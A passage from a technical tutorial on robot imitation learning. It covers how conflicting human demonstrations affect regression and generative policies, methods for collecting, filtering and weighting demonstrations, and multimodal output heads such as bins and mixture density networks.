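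The regression policy failed all 20 attempts, grasping the sensitive area each time. It appears to have been trained with absolute error instead of squared error, but when the demonstrations are split evenly between two behaviours, both losses allow a prediction in the middle.

A *flow policy*, which turns random numbers into an action in several steps, succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and used both sides about equally. It is a generative policy, meaning that it represents a distribution over actions and draws an action from it.

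Another generative policy always went to the same side and still succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%). Mode collapse did much less damage than mode averaging because either side was safe. A third policy used both sides almost equally but succeeded only 13 times. Reproducing both modes was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result, though 20 attempts are too few to rank the generative policies reliably.

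The task shows that conflicting demonstrations can ruin a regression policy on a real robot. It provides little evidence about how often this happens, because its designers put the sensitive area exactly where the average of the demonstrations falls.

### Whether modes explain the success of generative policies

Researchers usually explained the success of generative policies by saying that human demonstrations are multimodal and regression averages the modes. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, with inputs ranging from object positions to camera images and 3D point clouds. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more advanced network, so it was unclear whether the network or the generative method made the difference. Pan and colleagues used the same networks for regression as for the flow policies, setting the random input to zero and training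 the network to predict the action directly.

With the same networks, flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, most of which require high precision. The table averages the best success rates of three networks on tasks where the policy receives positions instead of images. Skilled teachers recorded the demonstrations for Square, Transport and Tool-Hang.

| Task | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
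| Square | 98% | 95% |
| Push-T | 96% | 93% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 96% |
| Transport | 83% | 61% |
| Tool-Hang | 79% | 53% |

The network mattered about as much as the training method. On Tool-Hang, regression succeeded in 40% of attempts with one network and 68% with another.

Near parity on Push-T and Kitchen is hard to explain if modes are the main difficulty, because researchers had regarded both tasks as multimodal. Pan and colleagues also looked for modes directly by drawing many actions from trained flow policies at states where a choice seemed likely, such as the symmetry axis of the T-shaped block and the start of the Kitchen task. The actions at each state formed a single cluster, and on Push-T every sampled path went to the same side.

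This evidence concerns the trained policy, though, and a policy can lose modes present in its data. The Push-T recordings discussed earlier do split between left and right pushes near the centre of the T, and an estimate of 1.07 modes is compatible with a split at only a few states. The same caution applies to the finding that executing the mean of 64 sampled actions hardly reduced success, because if the policy samples from only one mode, the mean of its samples lies in that mode.

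Pan and colleagues also tested data without disagreement. They took a flow policy trained on Tool-Hang, fixed its random input at zero so that each observation led to exactly one action, and kept only its successful attempts. New policies trained on these recordings succeeded 72% of the time with flow and 64% with regression, so modes can't account for all of flow's advantage. On the human recordings, the rates had been 78% and 58%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation among the human actions may account for a substantial part of the original gap. Another possibility is that regression learns a network's actions more easily than a person's, even when the person is consistent.

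Making the artificial teacher less consistent did not restore the gap. In a related test with smaller networks, Pan and colleagues added delays and noise to the teacher's actions. Averaged over three networks, flow led by 17 points with the consistent teacher and by 13 points with the delayed, noisy one.

Results are less clear for human teachers of mixed skill. On Transport with position inputs, regression reached 73% of flow's success rate when all the teachers were skilled, but 46% when their skill varied. With camera images, the two methods did about equally well on the mixed demonstrations, at 24% for regression and 27% for flow. Weaker teachers also make more errors and may use different strategies, so comparing skill levels doesn't isolate the effect of either.

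Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage to refining an action in several steps and training with added noise. A two-step policy that does both without learning a distribution performed about as well.

Given their results, modes are unlikely to be the main cause of the differences on these benchmarks. Modes can still cause harm, as regression's failure on tissue grasping and Shafiullah and colleagues' block-pushing results show. Both can be true if true conflicts are rare in most benchmarks but severe where they occur.

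### How sparse data lets regression switch instead of averaging

Pan and colleagues argue that regression can switch between conflicting actions because similar observations are rare. They point out that even a grid with two values per dimension needs 2ᵈ points to cover d dimensions. The Kitchen state has 30 numbers, so such a grid would have about a billion points, while the dataset has 566 demonstrations. Real observations occupy only a small part of that space, but the demonstrations may still cover that part thinly.

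In the obstacle example, suppose the vehicle can start anywhere across a lane 2 metres wide, and ten teachers start 20 centimetres apart and choose sides at random. The chosen side changes between neighbouring starting positions four or five times on average. A network that can switch from −0.5 to +0.5 within 2 centimetres can fit all ten recordings and give an in-between command for only about 4% or 5% of starting positions. If the network instead changes its command gradually over the full 20 centimetres, it gives an in-between command for almost half of them.

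With 2,000 recordings, the starting positions are only a millimetre apart, and every 2-centimetre stretch contains about twenty conflicting commands. The network's output can no longer change sharply enough between neighbouring positions to fit each command, so the network averages them. A policy that works with a small dataset can therefore fail as the dataset grows, if the new recordings cover the same region and the teachers still disagree.

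Pan and colleagues found that regression policies can change their actions at least as sharply as flow policies. They applied 64 slight disturbances to the robot at each of 100 ambiguous states and measured how much the predicted action changed relative to the size of the disturbance. They then averaged the largest ratio from each state. In Kitchen, the average was 14 for regression and 12 for flow. On Push-T, it was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow.

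Such policies can also vary their behaviour without making random choices. In 1,000 Kitchen attempts, the regression policy completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy. Datres and colleagues found something similar on UR3 BlockPush, where their regression policy reached 1.99 of 2 goals on average and the entropy of its block orders was 0.98 bits, close to an even split. The policy always gives the same output for the same input, so the starting positions must have determined the order.

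The places where such a policy switches between behaviours may be arbitrary, because they depend on where each teacher happened to start. A small error in the measured position can also move the policy across a boundary. The risk is greatest close to the decision, because later observations usually make the choice clear once the vehicle has begun to turn.

### What the benchmarks leave open about large real datasets

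Most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks with a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. Large real datasets can combine recordings from many operators, robots and workplaces. More operators probably bring more strategies, and more recordings make it more likely that two strategies appear at nearly the same observation. A benchmark with 206 demonstrations does not show either effect.

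Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets have as few modes as the simulated ones. Their estimator does not yet work on image-only data, because it needs a low-dimensional state to find neighbours. The position of the robot's arm is a poor substitute when the objects move around. Two recordings can have the same arm position but show the cup in different places, and the actions can then differ enough to look like a second mode. Differences in the cup's position can also blur two real modes into one broad cluster.

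Pan and colleagues also leave open how common multiple modes are when one policy learns many tasks. Instructions can remove some of the ambiguity in such data. For example, "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate" call for different actions in the same scene, but those actions conflict only if the policy does not receive the instruction.

### Telling tremor, preference and hidden context apart

Counting modes shows whether teachers acted differently, but it doesn't reveal whether they had different preferences or reacted to something hidden, such as the cyclist. A few further tests can separate these causes. They split the variance by a possible explanation c, such as the teacher's identity or the cyclist's position, instead of by mode:

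Var(a | s) = E[Var(a | s, c)] + Var(E[a | s, c])

where the averages on the right are taken over the values of c that occur at observation s. The first term is the variation that remains when c is known, and the second is the variation that c explains.

#### Repeating a demonstration

One teacher can perform the same task several times from the same starting point, with everything in the scene unchanged. If the actions form one cluster, the cluster's width measures how unsteady that teacher is. Ten repeats give the standard deviation to within about a quarter of its true value. If the actions form two clusters, the teacher is switching between strategies. Repeats do not reveal a constant bias.

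It helps to do this twice. In the second round, only what the robot's camera sees stays the same, while people and objects outside its view move as they normally would. If the teacher now produces two clusters instead of one, something outside the camera's view is probably affecting the decision.

Repeats use up recordings that could have covered new situations. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), for example, uses synthetic datasets of 1,000 recordings, so taking more actions at each observation leaves fewer distinct observations. A few repeats may also miss a mode. If an observation has four equally likely modes, five recordings include all four only 23% of the time. Repeats are therefore most useful at the few decision points where the estimator, or a network that predicts its own uncertainty, shows the largest disagreement.

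#### Comparing teachers

If the dataset records who gave each demonstration, c can be the teacher's identity. Suppose half the teachers always go left at the obstacle and half always go right. The total variance is 0.26, but the variance within each teacher's recordings is 0.01, so identity explains the remaining 0.25. If each teacher instead goes left half the time, identity explains none of the variance, and the variance within each teacher's recordings is still 0.26.

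Differences between teachers can also come from the conditions they worked in. One teacher may have worked only in the morning, or with the table in a different place, so all teachers should face the same set of starting situations. A small shift between two teachers' clusters is more likely to be a difference in habit than in strategy, especially if the clusters overlap.

#### Adding history, a goal or another sensor

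You can test for hidden context by training two networks to predict the action, one from the usual observation and one that also receives the suspected missing signal, and comparing their squared errors on demonstrations that neither was trained on. In the cyclist example, adding the cyclist's side to the input reduces the error from 0.26 to 0.01. If the teachers were instead following a preference, the error would stay at 0.26.

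The table shows the result each test would give at the obstacle. In the cyclist column, the cyclist appears equally often on each side, and every teacher steers to the side away from the cyclist.

| Test | Only tremor | Each teacher prefers one side | Hidden cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher repeats, whole scene fixed | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| One teacher repeats, only the camera's view fixed | One cluster | One cluster | Two clusters |
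| Compare teachers | Same cluster | Different clusters | Both clusters for every teacher |
| Add the cyclist's side as an input | Error stays at 0.01 | Error stays at 0.26 | Error falls from 0.26 to 0.01 |

Adding history to the input can lower the error even when no context was missing. Once a driver has started turning left, for example, the last few steering commands predict the next one very well, even if the driver chose the side arbitrarily. To avoid this, the history should end before the teacher starts to act on the decision. History can still supply context that is actually missing, such as an object that was visible two seconds earlier but has since left the picture.

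Goal labels have the same problem. An instruction the teacher received beforehand can explain the action, but a label added after watching the recording, such as "passed on the left", only describes what the teacher did. Such a label can still be useful for training, but the policy will need a way to choose the label when it acts on its own.

If the error does not fall, this rules out only the added signals. A broader test is to let teachers control the robot while seeing only what its sensors record. If they still divide into the same two groups and both groups succeed, the observation contains enough information and the groups differ in preference. If they start to hesitate or hit things they used to avoid, they were relying on something the sensors do not record.

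## Collecting and cleaning demonstrations so that they agree

Someone who knows why the recordings disagree can make new recordings that prevent the disagreement, filter out some demonstrations, give some of them less weight, or treat the recorded actions as rough versions of what the teachers meant. It makes sense to consider these remedies in that order, because only new recordings can add a sensor or a strategy that the dataset lacks, and the other remedies all require guessing what the teachers intended.

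### How much the teachers matter

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared operators of different skill on a benchmark called robomimic. Six people controlled a simulated robot remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The dataset labels the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". A separate dataset contains 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator.

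The table shows success rates on two tasks. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. BC is behaviour cloning from the current observation alone, and BC-RNN adds a recurrent network so that the policy also uses recent observations.

| Demonstrations | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
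| Worse operators (100) | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Okay operators (100) | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Better operators (100) | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Worse and better (200) | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |
| All six operators (300) | 86% | 100% | 53% | 78% |
| One experienced operator (200) | 95% | 100% | 79% | 84% |

The effect of the worse operators' data depended on the policy. On Square, adding their 100 demonstrations to the better operators' demonstrations lowered plain behaviour cloning from 59% to 47% but raised BC-RNN from 66% to 73%. A memory of recent observations may let the policy identify which operator's style it is following, so that it averages the styles less.

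The single experienced operator's data worked better than any mixture. One person is probably more consistent than four or six, but this operator may also have been more skilled, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of skill and consistency.

The 2021 figures are somewhat flattering, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each network at many points during training and reported its best result. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested only the final network, and BC-RNN then scored 67% on Square with all 300 demonstrations, compared with 78% in the table. A *diffusion policy*, a generative policy that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, reached 80% on Square and 97% on Can. *Drifting Field Policy* (Koo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 94.6% over Can, Square and an easier lifting task, but its policy also practised by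 trial and error with a reward for success, so the demonstrations alone did not produce that figure.

### Agreeing on one strategy

The easiest remedy is to tell the teachers which strategy to use. At the obstacle, the instruction "always pass on the left" leaves only one mode. "Pass on the left unless something blocks it" is usually better, because each view of the road still has one correct action, but the dataset contains passes on both sides and the policy can learn when to use each. The rule should refer only to things the machine observes, so it can't depend on the hidden cyclist.

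Teachers also have to agree on details they may hardly notice. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, for example, describes the runner-up in the MetaFine robot competition of November 2026, whose teacher was a script that could read exact object positions from the simulator. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up a letter-shaped peg and insert it into a slot with 4 mm of clearance. The training data included the script's ordinary demonstrations and the corrections it made by taking over whenever a trained policy got stuck.

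In the ordinary demonstrations, the gripper went straight down to the peg, but after a takeover it first rose by 2 cm. A policy trained on both kinds of data often hovered 1.5 to 2 cm above the grasp, where the two movements cancelled out. This happened in 48 of its 83 failures in one test. The team then changed the script to continue from the gripper's current height and added another round of takeovers. Attempts that never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 out of 480, although some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

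### Removing pauses

The script also paused for up to 25 steps to let the arm settle, and it held a fully inserted peg for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. The policy had no memory, and it predicted 32 actions at a time and carried out the first eight. One network failed all 240 attempts at the letter task, typically by inserting the peg and then holding on until time ran out.

A simplified example shows how a short pause can become an endless one. Suppose the teacher always waits 20 steps before opening the gripper, and the camera image stays the same throughout. In 13 of those 20 frames, the next eight recorded actions are all "hold", so even for the eighth action, "hold" outnumbers "open" by 13 to 7. This policy was trained on absolute error, so it predicts the median, which is "hold" for all eight actions. After it executes them, the image is unchanged, so it outputs eight holds again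 and never opens the gripper. If the teacher waits only three steps, the gripper is opening by the third action in two of the three frames, so the policy opens it too.

The team capped waits at three steps and made the script release the peg as soon as it was in place. These and some other changes to the data raised successes from 34 to 61 in 80 attempts, even though the new dataset was slightly smaller (3,818 demonstrations instead of 4,067).

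With human teachers, the obvious fix is to delete the idle frames, except where waiting is part of the task, as when the teacher holds two parts together until the glue sets. The policy then needs an input that changes during the wait, such as a clock.

*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* draws two general conditions from these failures, and a teacher that succeeds nearly every time can still meet neither. The teacher should give the same action in states that the policy cannot tell apart, and it should leave enough margin for the policy to succeed even when slightly off.

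### Screening new demonstrations

People may not follow instructions, so it helps to check each new demonstration against those already collected. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues proposed such a check, called ELICIT, in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022). Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues describe the method in *Learning to Discern* (2023) as comparing the actions in a new demonstration with the predictions of an expert policy.

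Suppose the expert policy predicts −0.5 at the obstacle. A new recording of −0.43 differs by only 0.07 and passes the check, while a recording of +0.5 differs by 1.0 and fails, even though it may be a good demonstration. Screening measures agreement with the first demonstrator, so the first strategy should be a deliberate choice. A mismatch also means little at observations the expert never visited, because the policy's predictions are unreliable there. A demonstration that fails the check at those observations may fill a gap in the dataset.

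Kuhar and colleagues tested ELICIT as a way to choose among finished recordings. Each method picked 50 of 150 Square demonstrations by operators it had not seen. ELICIT picked 23 from the better operators, while random choice picked 18. BC-RNN succeeded in 38% of attempts when trained on ELICIT's selection and 20% when trained on the random one. This test leaves out the main advantage of screening during collection, which is that the operator can try again.

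### Assisting the operator

Agreeing on a strategy does not make operators' movements steadier. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a copilot that adds a small correction to each command the operator sends to the robot arm. The operator still decides where to go and when to grasp, while the copilot helps with alignment and contact.

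The copilot trained with a simulated operator built from less than five minutes of recorded real remote control. The simulated operator copies commands from the recorded moments most similar to the current one. Through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward, the copilot learned to help this operator finish the task.

Twelve novices used the copilot on a real robot arm to mesh gears and insert pegs, and four experienced operators used it to thread nuts onto bolts. Sha and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on gear-meshing recordings from five of the novices, with and without assistance. In one comparison, each dataset contained all the successes from the same number of attempts, and in the other, each contained 34 successful demonstrations.

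| Result in 20 attempts | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of recording attempts: grasped | 7 | 18 |
| Same number of recording attempts: inserted | 1 | 11 |
| Same number of successes: grasped | 6 | 19 |
| Same number of successes: inserted | 0 | 9 |

A difference of nine insertions to none is unlikely to be luck, even with only twenty attempts. Removing failed demonstrations could not have closed this gap, because every demonstration in both datasets had succeeded. Sha and colleagues attribute the gap to the large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental contacts in the unassisted recordings.

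The copilot mainly reduces execution error. It leaves the overall plan to the operator, so two people who prefer different sides of an obstacle would probably still produce two modes in the data. People may also move differently once they have help, which the simulated operator does not capture.

### Filtering finished recordings

Often the recordings already exist and nobody can repeat them. Choosing which ones to train on is called *curation*. The choice can depend on how good a demonstration looks or on how training on it affects the policy.

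#### Learning what a good demonstration looks like

Kuhar and colleagues start from human labels. Their method works in five steps:

1. Label some demonstrations as good, okay or bad.
2. Cut them into short segments, and add to each observation how far through the demonstration it occurred.
3. Train a network to summarise each segment in a few numbers, so that segments of the same quality lie close together. Opening and closing segments are an exception. They look much the same at every skill level, so the network groups them by their place in the task.
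4. Train a second network on pairs of segments to give the one from the better demonstration a higher score.
5. Score the segments of each unlabelled demonstration, and keep the demonstrations with the largest share of good segments.

In the test with unfamiliar operators, the method chose 50 demonstrations, 39 of them from the better group. BC-RNN trained on these succeeded in 44% of attempts, close to the 46% it reached when all 50 came from that group. On a real robot that stacked cubes, the method's selection led to eight successes in ten attempts, compared with five for a random selection.

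When the labelled examples came from the same operators as the unlabelled ones, the policy trained on 50 of the best labelled demonstrations and 50 selected ones reached 66%, the same as with perfect selection. Mandlekar and colleagues also obtained 66% from the better operators alone, but BC-RNN reached 78% with all 300 demonstrations, so even perfect selection did worse than keeping everything.

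#### Measuring what a demonstration does to the policy

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, rank demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success. Among recent curation methods, theirs has the most convincing results on real robots. They first train a policy on all the data and record some rollouts, each of which scores R = +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Leaving out a constant factor, and treating rollouts as equally long, the influence of a demonstration d is

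influence(d) = average over rollouts of R · Σ Σ I(a′, a)

where a′ runs over the actions in the rollout and a over the actions in the demonstration. I(a′, a) estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action a′ if training gave slightly more weight to a. The method calculates this from the network's gradients, without retraining the policy for each demonstration. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed rollouts gets a low score, and the lowest-scoring demonstrations are the ones to remove. The user has to decide how many.

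On a real robot that tied a rope in a figure of eight, this improved the success rate by 38% using 25 rollouts. The benefit varied a lot between the robomimic tasks. On a two-arm task, a variant that also penalises erratic demonstrations beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the data. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate.

Other methods try to avoid the rollouts. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates each demonstration's effect on prediction error for held-out recordings. It reports success rates up to 23.2% higher on robomimic and up to 30.0% higher on real robots than those of methods that compare states and actions. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) scores demonstrations by running them through a pretrained policy, without computing gradients. On three benchmarks, it matched methods that measure each demonstration's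 effect on the policy, with much less computation.

#### Filtered data compared with all the data

Xu and colleagues tested nine selection methods on Square, including their own implementation of CUPID, and compared them with random selections and the full dataset. No selection beat training on all 300 demonstrations by a statistically significant margin. CUPID came close when it kept 225 of them, with 82.0% success compared with 79.7% for the full dataset, but the uncertainty in that difference ranges from 1.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. CUPID's rankings were also unstable, with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31 between three repetitions of the scoring.

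Simple rules did about as well. Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half. One rule designed to increase diversity did worse than random selection. It kept 75 demonstrations, 51 from the worse operators and two from the better ones, and gave 42% success, compared with 62.5% for a random 75.

The way a policy is tested can also make filtering appear to help. When Xu and colleagues reported the best result from each training run, keeping the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final networks from the same training seeds with four times as many rollouts, the filtered data did slightly worse, at 79.5% compared with 80.5% for the full dataset. Filtering therefore needs to be compared with training on the full dataset, because beating a random subset of the same size only shows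 that the filter is better than deleting at random.

### How a filter can delete a valid strategy

Suppose 90 teachers pass the obstacle on the left and 10 pass on the right. Both sides are safe, and the commands on each side have the usual standard deviation of 0.1. The average command is −0.4. The variance is 0.01 within modes plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09 between them, so the overall standard deviation is √0.10, or 0.32. A right pass at +0.5 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations from the average. A common outlier rule removes everything more than two standard deviations from the average, so it would delete practically every right pass and no left passes.

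Filtering reduces the lowest possible squared-error loss from 0.10 to 0.01 and changes a regression policy's steering from −0.4 to −0.5, further from the obstacle. But it removes every example of passing on the right, which the policy would need if a parked van blocked the left. If the ten teachers went right because of a cyclist the camera missed, filtering has also deleted the only sign that the observation was incomplete.

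The same filter keeps a command of −0.2 from a teacher who meant to pass on the left and nearly hit the obstacle, because it is only 0.6 standard deviations from the overall average. If the recordings are grouped into modes first, the filter instead keeps the right passes, which are close to their own group's average, and removes the −0.2 command, which is three standard deviations from the left group's average. Someone should still watch a small group's recordings and check that they succeeded before deciding what to do with the group.

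A filter can make this mistake even if it doesn't use the actions. If passing on the right takes longer, keeping only the shortest demonstrations also removes that route.

Agia and colleagues built a real task with this problem. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and putting it down closer. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. For the test, they redistributed the weight inside the bin, where the robot could not see it, and this made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always tried to slide the bin and failed every time.

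Two methods that favour consistent demonstrations did not help, because they rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality. The resulting policies kept sliding the bin. CUPID without the penalty for erratic demonstrations reached 84% to 88%. It had no successful rollouts to learn from, but it traced the failures back to the sliding demonstrations. This depended on running the rollouts with the altered bin, since with the original bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded and those demonstrations would have kept a high score.

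### Weighting teachers by their expertise

Instead of deleting demonstrations, training can count some of them less. Sagheb and Losey write the loss for this as

−Σ R(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where R lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary behaviour cloning sets R to 1 everywhere, and a filter sets it to 0 for whatever it removes.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) estimates R from the data. Sagheb and Losey explain that this method treats a teacher as more expert at observations where that teacher acts consistently, and that it requires each demonstration to be labelled with the teacher who recorded it.

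Weighting demonstrations by their reliability can work better than filtering them. Suppose two teachers both mean to steer −0.5, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. The plain average of one recording from each is typically off by 0.16, which is worse than the 0.1 from using the careful teacher alone. Weighting the recordings in inverse proportion to their variances, at 0.9 and 0.1, reduces the typical error to 0.095, because the shaky teacher's recording still contains a little information that a filter would discard.

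But a consistent teacher isn't necessarily a skilled one. A teacher who always oversteers by the same amount looks like an expert. A careful teacher who alternates between left and right has a variance of 0.26 instead of 0.01, so the same rule would give them 1/26 of the weight of someone who always goes left. Kuhar and colleagues argue that no method can reliably estimate expertise without outside information about quality. In their test on Square with familiar operators, expertise weighting reached 54%, compared with 44% for random selection and 66% for their own method with labels.

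A related method, from Sasaki and Yamashina's *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), weights each action by the probability that the previous version of the policy assigned to it. This moves the policy towards the most common action. It works well if most recordings are right and the rest are random errors, but it also suppresses a valid strategy that few teachers use.

### Reinterpreting imprecise actions

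Filters and weights both assume that the right action is somewhere in the recordings. Sagheb and Losey instead allow the policy to learn an action near the recorded one that nobody demonstrated. Their method, Counter-BC, uses a policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and it works as follows:

1. Around each recorded action, sample a set of alternatives within a radius Δ. These are the *counterfactual* actions, which the teacher might have meant.
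2. Calculate how probable the current policy π considers each action in the set.
3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set, and call the result π̂.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce −Σ π̂(a′ | s) · log π(a′ | s), summed over the actions a′ in every set, and repeat from step 2.

If P is the total probability that π gives to the set, the loss for one recording equals H(π̂) − log P. The entropy H is low when the policy concentrates its probability on one action, and −log P is low when the policy stays within Δ of the recording. The loss does not favour the recorded action over its neighbours in the set. Because a network's output tends to change gradually between similar observations, training can produce a smooth rule that approximately fits many recordings. This is what Sagheb and Losey mean by a simple explanation of the data.

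If the recorded steering values at two almost identical observations are −0.43 and −0.58, a radius of 0.2 allows −0.63 to −0.23 for the first and −0.78 to −0.38 for the second. A policy that steers −0.5 at both observations is within both ranges, so training does not push it to reproduce the difference between the recordings.

Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with 20 people, who each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck. They trained policies on 200 to 3,200 recorded pairs, with 50 rounds of training and testing per method. Counter-BC hit the puck more often, and took less time per hit, than ordinary behaviour cloning, a simplified form of expertise weighting and Sasaki and Yamashina's method. The expertise weighting was at a disadvantage because it had no labels showing who had recorded what. Robots trained with it stayed near their starting position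 and often missed the puck.

On robomimic's Can task with all six operators, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than behaviour cloning's, but training took about five times as long. The policies in these experiments output a single Gaussian, so the results do not show whether Counter-BC would improve a diffusion policy.

With actions scaled to a maximum length of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of about 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for novices. If the radius is much larger than the teachers' errors, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than ordinary behaviour cloning.

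The radius should also be less than half the distance between two valid actions. With a radius of 0.6, the sets around −0.5 and +0.5 both contain 0, so a policy that confidently drives straight into the obstacle has the lowest possible loss. Even with a smaller radius, Counter-BC is a poor fit for data with several valid actions. Sagheb and Losey expect it to settle on one side of an obstacle, but they leave the question to future work. This is not certain with a single Gaussian, because a policy that always goes left still has a large loss on every recording that goes right.

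### What is lost when only one strategy remains

Training on one strategy makes the policy simpler, and a single strategy can be enough, as it was for tissue grasping. It is risky if the robot will meet situations where that strategy isn't available. For example, a robot that has only learned to reach around the left of a box has no alternative when something blocks that side.

Keeping only the demonstrations that pass the obstacle on the left removes the observations recorded on the right. If a gust pushes the vehicle to the right of the obstacle, the policy receives views that were missing from its training data, and its errors can compound. Discarding one strategy also removes half of the recordings when teachers split evenly between the two, including examples of steps that both strategies share, such as approaching the obstacle and returning to the lane.

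Where these losses matter, the alternative is to keep both strategies and give the policy a way to choose between them. This could be an extra input, such as a route command, or a policy that can represent several separate actions for the same observation. Having both strategies in the data is not enough by itself. In the recycling bin example, a third of the demonstrations used pick-and-place, but the diffusion policy trained on all of them never did.

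## Predicting several possible actions with bins, mixtures and latent codes

A regression policy outputs only one action, so if the demonstrations contain two good strategies for the same observation, it outputs an action between them. A network can instead output probabilities for several actions, and the policy then picks one.

### Bins

The simplest method turns regression into classification:

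1. Divide the range of the action into bins.
2. Replace each recorded action with the number of its bin.
3. Train the network to output a probability for every bin. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded bin.
4. To act, draw a bin according to these probabilities, or take the most probable one, and output the bin's centre.

This loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often teachers used each bin. Suppose ten bins of width 0.2 cover the steering range from −1 to 1, and the teachers at the obstacle are evenly split. The bins centred on −0.5 and +0.5 then get about 34% each, and their neighbours get 8% each. The two bins that meet at 0 get less than 0.1% each, so the vehicle almost never drives into the obstacle.

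ALVINN's 45 direction units worked in a similar way, and the van's oscillation at forks shows a weakness of the method. If two bins are almost equally probable, small changes in the camera image can switch the choice from one frame to the next. Drawing a bin at random every frame has the same problem. If the policy predicts a whole chunk of actions at once, it chooses less often, and if it sees its recent observations, it can tell which way it has started to go.

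Bins also make the output less precise. With a width of 0.2, the output can be off by up to 0.1, and is typically off by 0.2/√12, or 0.06. A hundred bins reduce this to 0.006, but each bin then has a tenth as many recordings. The loss also does not account for which bins are neighbours, so it penalises a near miss as much as steering to the wrong side.

#### Combining halves of two modes

An arm with seven joints and ten bins per joint has ten million possible combinations, too many to treat as separate classes. A simpler option is to predict each joint's bin separately, but this can combine parts of different strategies.

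The two-link arm can reach a point 1.4 link lengths away by bending its elbow in either direction. With the shoulder angle measured from the direction of the target, one solution has the shoulder at −45° and the elbow at +90°, and the other has them at +45° and −90°. Separate bins for each joint correctly give each of these angles a probability of one half. But if the policy draws the two angles independently, half of its draws pair the shoulder of one solution with the elbow of the other. The hand then ends up 2 link lengths from the target, whereas the straight arm that squared error produces misses by only 0.6.

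Independent draws can also split a chunk, with the opening actions going left and the later ones going right. A network can avoid both problems by predicting the numbers one at a time and feeding each choice back in before making the next, but this is slow for long chunks. Alternatively, each option can describe a complete action, as in mixtures and clusters.

### Mixture density networks

Bishop's *mixture density network* keeps the actions continuous. For each observation, it outputs the parameters of a mixture of m Gaussians:

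p(a | s) = Σ αᵢ(s) · N(a; μᵢ(s), σᵢ(s)²)

Here αᵢ is the weight of component i, μᵢ its centre and σᵢ its width. A softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1, and an exponential keeps the widths positive. An action of c numbers requires (c + 2) · m outputs. Training minimises the average of −log p(a | s) over the recordings. With one component of fixed width, this is equivalent to minimising squared error.

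During training, each recording pulls on the components in proportion to their share of the probability at that point:

rᵢ = αᵢ N(a; μᵢ, σᵢ²) / Σ αⱼ N(a; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

A recording at −0.5 mostly moves the component closer to it, so the other can move towards +0.5. Two identical components would receive the same updates and never separate, so they have to start from different random values.

For the evenly split teachers at the obstacle, the best single Gaussian and the best two-part mixture compare as follows.

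| | Single Gaussian | Two-part mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.75 nats | −0.19 nats |
| Density at 0 (collision) | 0.78 | 0.000015 |
| Density at −0.5 or +0.5 | 0.48 | 2.0 |

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The mixture's value can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. The two log-likelihoods differ by less than one nat, but the single Gaussian's density at the collision point is about 50,000 times as high as the mixture's.

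The mixture's overall mean is still 0, so a policy that executes the mean still crashes. Instead, the policy should pick a component by weight, then execute that component's centre or sample an action around it.

Bishop tested the method on inverse kinematics for a two-joint arm. The network received the desired hand position and predicted the joint angles, with two components for the two ways of bending the elbow. The hand position calculated from the predicted angles had a typical error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0578 for a least-squares network. Each component's centre contains both joint angles, so the method does not combine the shoulder angle from one solution with the elbow angle from the other.

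A mixture with too few components still averages. With three strategies and two components, one component may have to cover two strategies, and its centre then falls between them. Components can also become too narrow. If one is centred exactly on a recorded action, halving its width lowers the loss on that recording by up to 0.69 nats, and repeated halving can lower the loss without limit. Using an exponential to compute the width keeps it above zero but still lets it get very close, so it makes sense to set a minimum width. The risk is greatest when each observation occurs only once, because a large network can then fit a separate, very narrow component to every recording.

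### Behavior Transformers

Shafiullah and colleagues combine classification with regression in their Behavior Transformer, or BeT:

1. Group all actions in the dataset into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each action is close to one of them.
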